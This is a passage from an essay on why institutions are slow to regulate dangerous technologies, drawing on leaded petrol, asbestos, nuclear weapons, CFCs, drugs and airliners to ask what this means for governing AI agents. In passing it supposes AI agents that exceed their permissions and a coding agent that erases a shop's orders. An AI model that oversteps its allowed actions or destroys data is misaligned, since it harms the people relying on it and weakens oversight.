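The lag in the US was therefore 51 years, from 1922 to 1973. Germany limited lead in petrol a year earlier, in 1972. The lag was only two years if we count New York's ban, but that ban did not last. It was 73 years if we count to 1995, when American drivers could no longer buy leaded petrol. The last service stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021 (UN News, *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'*), 99 years after Clark's warning. Less than 20 years earlier, 117 countries were still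 using it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021).

Nobody in 1925 could have proved what low doses of lead do to children. The committee had described studies that might find out, but the government left the subject to the companies that sold the product. Because the government lacked the will to pursue the question, the knowledge was missing for another 40 years.

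### Asbestos in Britain

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. The first warning came in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs (Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*). A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Two more inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910. No one acted on the reports, although no one had refuted them.

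In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said ten people had worked in his room when he started and he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that employers were reportedly now taking considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry did not check what had happened to the other nine workers, and it left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

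Insurers reacted to the dangers of asbestos sooner than governments did. By 1918, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. This protected the companies from claims but did not make the air in factories any cleaner.

The first proper study came in 1930, when Edward Merewether and Charles Price examined 363 asbestos workers for the British government. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Two thirds of those with 20 or more years in the job had it, as did none of those with less than four. The study probably underestimated the problem, because people too ill to work had already left. Parliament's response looks fast, since Britain brought in the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, with medical checks and compensation.

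But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. People who cut, sprayed or repaired asbestos products elsewhere often breathed more of the dust than factory workers did. Others did not know they were breathing it. One London surgeon died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after walking as a student through hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation.

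Long delays between exposure and disease made weak asbestos rules easy to defend. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos dust. The people falling ill in 1930, 1955 or 1980 had worked in older and dustier conditions, so a company could always say that its present factories were safe. Disproving that claim would take another few decades, and by then the company could say the same about newer factories. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

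In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, sometimes after only months of exposure. New British rules in 1969 set a limit on factory dust but took no account of either cancer. According to a later estimate, one in ten workers exposed to dust at that limit would develop asbestosis. After a 1982 television documentary about a dying worker, the government tightened the limits and, in 1984, introduced licensing. It banned all asbestos in 1999.

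Asbestos insulated buildings against fire and made better brakes, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. But the journal underestimated the deaths and did little to show that asbestos was irreplaceable. Some American refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, rather than 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

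It is hard to say which British rule first reduced the harm. The 1999 ban came after most of the decline in use, since imports into the EU had already fallen from over 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993. The tighter rules of 1984 are a better candidate, although bad publicity and cheaper substitutes may have caused much of the decline. Counting to 1984 gives a lag of about 86 years. The lag would be one year if it were counted from the 1930 study and the 1931 rules were accepted as effective in the factories they covered, but the Factory Department itself did not find that disease rates had fallen.

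Before 1930 the government lacked solid knowledge, mainly because it had not looked for it. Deane had pointed out in 1898 that only reliable death statistics could settle the matter, and officials could have begun collecting them. From 1931 the government had both evidence and legal power, but inspectors rarely used that power.

Gee and Greenberg's chapter comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies. Contributors had to say when the first credible warning came, what authorities did about it, what losses resulted and what others could learn. These questions are close to the four dates used here, which makes the collection convenient. But every case concerns a hazard that authorities wrongly thought harmless, so the collection cannot show how often institutions are late. The editors looked for false alarms to include but found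 none they considered good enough. Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Greenberg helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, and Gee had been a union safety adviser who visited asbestos plants.

### Nuclear weapons

Scientists warned about the dangers of nuclear weapons before any existed. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a uranium bomb was possible. They added that its radiation would drift with the wind and that nobody could use it without killing large numbers of civilians. In June 1945 James Franck and six other scientists on the American bomb project warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race.

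The first rule on atomic weapons also came quickly. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. A year later Congress put the weapons programme under a civilian commission. These rules established who controlled the weapons within the United States but did not restrict other countries.

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mine onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the countries discussed inspection. Each side wanted the other to take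 the risk first. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons.

The United States needed no other country's permission to put locks on its nuclear weapons, but President Kennedy did not order them for the weapons in Europe until June 1962, almost 17 years after Hiroshima. These coded locks, called permissive action links, stop people from arming a weapon without the right code. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases had seen allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs with a single American sentry to guard them. Many officers disliked the locks because one might jam, or a code might not arrive, when they needed the weapon. American missile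 submarines had no comparable system until the 1990s.

Nuclear bombs also needed protection against exploding in a crash, which locks did not provide. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs aboard. As it fell, one bomb went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium. After the Greenland crash, the United States stopped its routine flights with nuclear-armed bombers. That same year it required new weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

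The clearest measured success was against a different harm, the fallout from nuclear tests. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers had expected, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such tests, in milk and children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. Strontium-90 levels fell over the following years, even though France and China kept testing in the open air.

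The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, is much harder to judge. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the five that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975, but only nine have it today. Supporters credit the treaty for much of the difference. Sceptics reply that many countries gave up the idea because the United States promised to defend them, or because a bomb cost too much. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea signed, left and built weapons.

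Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this does not show that the rules work, because fear of retaliation and luck could also explain it. Serious false alarms continued long after the treaty. In 1979 a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false. He recognised a rare failure in a system he was supposed to trust, which is the task Bainbridge found so difficult for supervisors.

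If the 1963 test ban counts as the first rule that demonstrably worked, control came 23 years after Frisch and Peierls' warning and nine years after fallout first became a public issue in 1954. The main problem was a lack of power rather than a lack of knowledge. No institution could bind both superpowers, and neither trusted the other enough to create one. The American government did have the power to require locks and crash safety, but it was slow to use it.

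### How much the lag depends on the dates

For leaded petrol and nuclear weapons, a credible warning came before wide use, and for the other two it came within about 20 years. Late warnings therefore explain little of the delay. The length of the lag depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. The shorter lags in the last column of the table mostly come from starting the count at a conclusive study instead of the first warning. For leaded petrol, only eight years passed between Patterson's 1965 paper and the American rule. The longer lags come from ending the count at a complete ban or full coverage.

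The lag for AI also depends on where we start counting. If Wiener's 1960 article counts as the first credible warning about machines that act too fast for people to correct, the lag has already reached 66 years. If we start in 2025, when companies began to release many more agents and give them more autonomy, it is about one year. The later date is fairer to today's regulators, since nothing like a modern agent existed in 1960. But even an eight-year lag from 2025 would last until 2033, and the length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling in months.

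| Technology | Wide use | First credible warning | First rule | First rule that demonstrably reduced harm | Regulatory lag | Lag with other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | About 1820 | 1817 | 1826 (Alabama), 1838 (federal) | 1852 | 35 years | 16 to 54 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | Mid-1930s | 1922 | 1924 (New York) | 1973 | 51 years | 8 years, or 99 to the worldwide end |
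| Asbestos, Britain | 1890s | 1898 | 1931 | 1984 (uncertain) | About 86 years | 1 to 101 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1950s (first used 1945) | 1940 | 1945 | 1963 (fallout only) | 23 years | 9 years, or 28 to the 1968 treaty |

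## Why do institutions fall behind?

Scholars have tried for a century to explain why institutions are so often late to control a technology. Some blame the speed of technological change, and others the interests of the people who profit from it. The answer affects what to do about AI, because faster procedures will not help much if the people in charge do not want to act.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

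In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that people usually change their tools first and adapt their laws, customs and beliefs later. He called the delay cultural lag. His theory predicts the longest lags in institutions far removed from the technology, so a company that owns machines should adapt to them sooner than a city government.

Ogburn's most detailed example was injury at work. Accidents were rare on farms with simple tools, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made accidents common, and Ogburn estimated that American workers needed a system of automatic compensation by 1850–70. Most industrial states did not have one until about 1915, roughly half a century later. Until then, injured workers still had to sue, and in the first decade of the twentieth century New York insurers reported paying only one in eight.

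Habit doesn't explain this delay very well. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so American legislators had a model to copy. The law had also adapted to industry quite early, but in the employers' favour. Judges began to accept new defences for employers in 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States. One of them blocked a worker's claim if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Ogburn saw part of the problem himself: workers needed the change, but the legislators who had to make it also represented the people who would pay for it.

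He also admitted that lags are hard to measure. Once somebody thinks of a better arrangement, the existing one seems to lag, even if nobody could have proposed the improvement earlier.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, customers depend on the product, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. If he is right, regulators will act either early on poor information or late against strong opposition.

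Leaded petrol fits the second half well, since a whole industry depended on it by the time anyone measured the damage. It fits the first half less well, because scientists predicted the harm early but could not prove it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found a similar problem in fishing. When nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and fleets catch too many.

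*Social Control of Technological Risks* also shows that the dilemma is weaker than it sounds, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A chemist can predict the effects of a new engine's exhaust before millions of people drive with it, because the pollutants are already known. Regulators have had the most trouble where the cause of harm was newly discovered, where the harm depended on how people behaved, or where the technology was a broad and loosely defined set of abilities. AI agents seem to fit the last two descriptions, though some of their failures, such as deleting a database, are familiar.

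Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that he also proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. He advised people to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

### Marchant's pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant set it out in 2011, and argued that technology was speeding up while the law was, if anything, slowing down. Each branch of government has its own reason for delay:

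- **Legislatures** can deal with only a few of the issues before them, often need a crisis to act, and may not return to a subject for decades.
- **Agencies** must produce more and more analysis to justify a rule and defend it in court.
- **Courts** follow precedent, and a single case can take years.

For example, by the time an American appeals court ruled in 2001 on what Microsoft had done to its competitors six years earlier, the software at issue was obsolete.

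Laws written as if scientific knowledge won't change can also fall behind, and they can end up too strict as well as too lax. In 1958, when scientists thought cancer-causing substances were rare, the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists later found that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of possible carcinogens. The law was now too strict, but Congress did not change it until 1996.

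Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a Deloitte survey which found that the US government had never updated 68% of its federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. Old rules may still work well, so these figures are limited evidence that institutions have fallen behind. Marchant also accepts that delay can be useful, since an early law may commit a country to the wrong version of a technology.

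The historical cases do not fit the view that institutions fall behind mainly because technology changes quickly. If speed were the main problem, the longest lags would occur where technology changes fastest. Regulators had plenty of time to catch up with asbestos, which is a mineral, and with the lead additive that Ethyl sold essentially unchanged for half a century, but they still fell behind on both.

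### Obstacles that do not depend on speed

A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, because it runs the tests, employs the specialists and decides what to publish. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that regulators need better technology and, above all, skilled people who understand the technologies they regulate. Such people are difficult to hire when the companies can pay them far more.

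The gains from a technology also tend to come early and go to a few people, while the harms come later and are spread over many. Suppose a product earns one company $100 million a year and costs each of 50 million people $4. The total harm is $200 million, twice the gain. The company has good reason to hire lobbyists to defend the product, but hardly anyone will spend a day campaigning to save $4. Many of the people harmed won't know they are losing money.

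Competition can keep a company from being careful even when it wants to be. Suppose two AI companies could each delay a release by three months to test it. If both wait, each earns $10 million. If only one waits, it earns $4 million and its rival earns $13 million. If neither waits, each earns $8 million. Each company earns more by releasing at once, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both waited than if neither did. A rule that binds both would solve the problem, but there may be nobody to impose one when the competitors are countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union found with nuclear weapons.

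Organisations can also get used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a ring. They studied the damage, decided the remaining margin was safe, and kept flying. When later flights came back with damaged rings, they treated the damage as an expected and acceptable risk.

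The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold might stop the rings from sealing. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, when the rings had suffered some of their worst damage. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan concluded that each decision had seemed reasonable in light of the one before, and that the managers had not broken the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

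This differs from approval fatigue, because the shuttle engineers read the evidence closely. But each safe return made the damage look less serious. A company whose agents sometimes exceed their permissions without causing harm could make the same mistake. Many anomalies really are harmless, though, and the engineers didn't have Vaughan's hindsight about which one would be fatal.

### Why do rules so often follow disasters?

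A disaster removes several of these obstacles at once. It shows the danger is real, which ends much of the argument over evidence. Harm that was scattered now has identifiable victims, whose families and neighbours demand action, and politicians risk more by doing nothing than by offending an industry. Congress passed its first boiler law within weeks of the steamboat disasters of 1838.

If this explanation is right, sudden deaths should lead to rules sooner than slow ones. The history of leaded petrol supports this. New York banned sales soon after the laboratory deaths of 1924, but leaded petrol went on gradually poisoning the public for another half century. Asbestos also killed slowly, and in Britain a comparable shock came only with a television documentary.

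Rules written after a disaster may still be poor, as that boiler law was. Politicians want to be seen to act, and the public may lose interest before anyone finds out whether the rules work.

### Which remedy deals with which obstacle?

Since the obstacles differ, no single remedy deals with all of them.

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law (guidelines, codes and voluntary standards) | Slow lawmaking | Experts can write and revise it quickly | Companies can often ignore it |
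| Expiry clauses | Outdated rules | A law lapses unless legislators renew it | Opponents can end a useful law by blocking renewal |
| Licensing | Control that comes too late; fear of moving first | Every company must show that its product is safe before selling it | Early evidence may be poor, and established firms can afford licences more easily |
| Liability | Private gains and scattered harms | The company pays for the damage it causes | Victims may be unable to prove the cause, or the company may be bankrupt by then |
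| Duties to disclose | Companies know more than regulators | Outsiders see test results and accidents | A company cannot disclose what it chose not to study |

None of these measures fully prevents people from getting used to danger. Disclosure helps if outsiders see a warning sign before the company has explained it away. But outsiders also need the power to stop the work, because an organization can hear a warning and still go ahead, as NASA did when it launched despite the engineers' concerns.

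### The case for soft law

Soft law creates expectations that no government directly enforces. Marchant argued in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that waiting for legislation is irresponsible. He recalled that 15 years earlier some people had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no binding law specific to it. Soft law can also cross borders, and the people who write it can drop what doesn't work.

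Thierer, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls soft law a second-best option for a Congress that rarely passes technology bills. He still accepts immediate regulation, and perhaps bans, for some technologies, and argues that restrictions are easiest to justify when the harm is likely, irreversible or catastrophic. He also says soft law depends on courts and regulators that can punish companies after something goes wrong.

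The obvious weakness of soft law is enforcement. Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. Marchant argues that others can enforce soft law indirectly. Leading journals refuse stem-cell papers from scientists who have not followed agreed standards, insurers can refuse cover, and courts can hold a company liable for ignoring the accepted practice of its industry.

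These methods work when the enforcer controls something the company cannot do without. A scientist needs to publish, but an AI company can sell its product without a journal's approval. Asbestos factories kept operating even after insurers refused to cover their workers. Marchant himself says AI is a harder case because following some guidelines would mean giving up profits, for example by not using AI to manipulate people. Soft law therefore seems best suited to technical standards that companies want anyway, and to testing rules that governments may later make binding.

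### Does the law need to catch up at all?

Some critics think it is misleading to say that law lags behind technology. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, argued that most new technologies require little change in the law. Murder is illegal whatever the weapon, and existing traffic laws apply to new car models.

Judges must decide the cases before them even when the law is unclear and parliament hasn't acted. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex, a system for sending typed messages over a wire, took effect. The law had one rule for letters and another for telephone calls. A telex was written like a letter but arrived at once like a call, and the court chose the telephone rule. Bennett Moses acknowledges that legal changes made by courts are slow and piecemeal, but thinks they are sometimes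 better than new legislation.

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) replaced the image of a race with four problems that a new technology can cause. The technology may need a special law, make an existing rule uncertain, be wrongly covered or left out by a rule written without it in mind, or remove a rule's original purpose. This list is more useful than saying "the law is behind" because a legislator can use it to identify what to fix. If the shop's coding agent erases the shop's orders, contract law already applies, and the owner may only need a court to settle whether the programmer or the software company is responsible. But if nobody has a duty to report such accidents to a regulator, a court could not easily solve that problem.

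In later work, Bennett Moses also argued that "technology" is a poor target for regulation. The usual reasons to regulate, such as preventing injury or protecting privacy, seldom apply to one technology alone. A law against discrimination by AI in hiring, for example, could leave an employer free to discriminate with a spreadsheet. UNSW Allens Hub (2022), the research centre she directs, told the Australian government that AI had no legal framework of its own, "and rightly so".

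*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and treats hasty legislation as a greater danger than the technology. On this view, general principles of contract, compensation for injury and due process have lasted because they apply to everyone, and special laws for each invention weaken them. *Can Law Keep Up?* is also optimistic about the law, but it describes law as a technology that people build and can therefore redesign to keep up.

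The critics are right that existing law usually covers a new technology, but a law can apply from the first day and still do very little. Negligence law covered American factory accidents throughout Ogburn's half century, yet most injured workers in the New York figures got nothing. Manslaughter law covered steamboat crews, but boilers kept exploding. General law works mainly after the harm, and only if victims can identify who caused it and afford to sue. It protects much less against harms that are slow, widely shared or too large for any company to pay for.

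### Does speed or power explain more?

In the four historical cases, power explains more of the institutions' delay than the speed of technological change does, if power includes the ability to keep a subject off the agenda. Congress had good research on boilers long before it required a proper test, Britain hardly enforced its asbestos rules, and the lead industry controlled the research on its own product. Nuclear weapons did change quickly, but the main obstacle to controlling them was mistrust between the superpowers.

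Governments could also move fast when they wanted to, as Truman did when he took control of the atomic bomb. Some of the slowness resulted from the power of wealthy opponents, who can use every hearing and appeal to cause delay. But quick action alone was not enough, as New York's ban on leaded petrol did not last.

These cases cannot show what happens when a technology changes as quickly as AI. Suppose a regulator with full political support takes three years to write a rule. In that time, the length of the tasks that agents can complete will grow about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months, or 512-fold if it doubles every four. A rule that names a particular level of ability could be out of date before it takes effect, but a rule that agents may not delete records without a backup would probably still make sense.

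## When did institutions keep up, and does the record of failure mislead?

Institutions have sometimes controlled a dangerous technology within a few years of a warning. The best-known examples are ozone-depleting chemicals, recombinant DNA, American medicines and airliners. If such cases are common, people who cite the failures to control lead and asbestos may have picked the worst examples.

### The ozone layer

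Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead in petrol, also headed the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They told reporters that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFC sprays.

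Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, describe a familiar reaction from industry. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists worked for the KGB. But some companies turned against CFCs. SC Johnson sold CFC-free sprays and advertised against those that contained them. Almost every American company had switched by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays. Most of Europe kept using them, and makers of refrigerators and air conditioners everywhere claimed to have no alternative.

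In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and the scientists could not yet prove that CFCs had caused it. Even so, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s.

That would not have been enough to save the ozone layer, but the treaty's members could tighten it as the science changed, which IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes as important to its success. Between 1990 and 2016 they amended it five times to cover more chemicals and brought deadlines forward six times. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 they paid the extra costs of poorer countries that joined. By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the controlled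 chemicals. Andersen and colleagues give an insiders' account, since they all worked on ozone protection and one of them ran the treaty's secretariat, but few people dispute the phase-out itself.

People disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. Dialogue Earth stresses that DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, so it could profit from a ban. MIT Technology Review stresses that DuPont spent $500 million on developing substitutes after the treaty had created a market for them. Both accounts fit the prices. CFCs cost less than $2 a kilogram, and experts estimated in 1987 that the replacements would cost three to five times as much. DuPont therefore had a promising chemical but little reason to finish developing it until governments restricted the cheaper one. The replacement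 is a strong greenhouse gas, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce its use too.

The regulatory lag was 13 years, from the 1974 warning to the 1987 treaty, compared with 51 for leaded petrol. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The weather can easily hide such progress for a year. The American weather and ocean agency (NOAA, 2026) reports a greater loss in 2026 but considers the long-term recovery on track.

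### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or joining their DNA to that of animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied.

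About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. In June 1976, less than two years after the letter, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines. It later relaxed them in stages as the feared dangers failed to appear.

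Critics objected that scientists had regulated themselves. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The guidelines also bound only institutions that took NIH money, so private companies could legally ignore them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of local residents reviewed them. The panel let the work continue under slightly stricter rules than NIH's, which suggests that scientists could have shared the decision with the public without much loss to their research.

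Asilomar is weaker evidence of successful control than its reputation suggests. Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody can show that the guidelines prevented any harm. It does show that researchers can stop and wait, and that officials can loosen a cautious rule when the evidence allows it. But stopping was unusually easy, because the work took place mostly in publicly funded laboratories and nobody was yet selling a product. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this approach.

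### Medicines in the United States

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a sweet-tasting industrial solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen the law had been stuck in Congress since 1933, but it passed in June 1938. The new law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

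The new law shifted the burden of missing evidence from patients to drug companies. Previously, officials had to prove that a medicine was dangerous while people went on taking it. Now the company had to wait before selling it, although it could start if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days.

In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA the month before, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She considered the safety evidence poor and asked for more. The company sent more data and complained to her superiors, but she was not satisfied, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. She then read a letter in a British medical journal linking the drug to nerve damage, and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 a German doctor reported that mothers who had taken thalidomide were having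 babies with missing or shortened limbs. Worldwide, the drug harmed about 10,000 children. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples for supposed research.

Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects when she first refused. The law helped protect against a harm nobody had predicted because it let her refuse on the grounds of inadequate evidence alone. In 1962 Congress went further and required companies to prove in controlled studies that a drug worked. The FDA also had to approve each drug, so companies could no longer sell one just because the agency had not objected.

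The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Defenders of the law reply that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market before 1962 and judged about three in ten ineffective. This supports the defenders on the number of drugs, but it does not show how many people died while waiting for an effective one, and those deaths are as hard to see as the birth defects that Kelsey prevented.

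### Airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. Under the American standard, a failure that would destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a plane crashes, the NTSB, which also investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, finds out why. The NTSB has been fully independent of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it can criticise an airline.

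Investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system for such incidents. NASA runs it because pilots might not report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. The FAA usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly.

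Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced about one chance in 350,000 of dying per flight in 1968–77 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Oversight accounts for only part of the improvement, since better engines, radar and flight simulators also contributed. Airlines also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because a crash kills customers and staff in public and frightens other passengers away.

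The later of Barnett's periods includes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes the sensor was wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew didn't know the system existed when they had to counteract it.

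The FAA cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification on its behalf. Under an arrangement adopted in 2009, Boeing's managers chose and supervised these employees. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the design, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the certification employees who answered the question reported undue pressure.

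Delegation alone does not explain the failure, because the FAA also delegated during the decades when flying became much safer. The more important change was that the people checking Boeing's work for the public now answered to Boeing's managers. The FAA was also slow to act. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months in the United States, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

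### How often do regulators act on a false alarm?

The same history can count as a success or a failure. EEA (2002), the European Environment Agency's announcement of *Late lessons from early warnings*, lists damage to the ozone layer among cases in which officials faced uncertainty or ignored clear evidence. Diplomats cite the response to ozone depletion as a model of early action. A 1994 book critical of environmentalists presented ozone depletion as an exaggerated scare.

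When a rule prevents harm, it also removes the evidence that it was needed. Slides by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) cite a UN estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures depend on a model of what would otherwise have happened. Nobody can identify a person whose cancer was prevented, whereas asbestos had identifiable victims.

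If failures are easier to remember than successes, the record makes institutions look worse than they are. But regulators can also fail by restricting something harmless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for such false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and Hansen and Tickner expanded on the work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had called unnecessary regulation. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. A case counted as a false alarm if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later science had shown with at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. The researchers relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national reviews, then on individual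 studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Authorities never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

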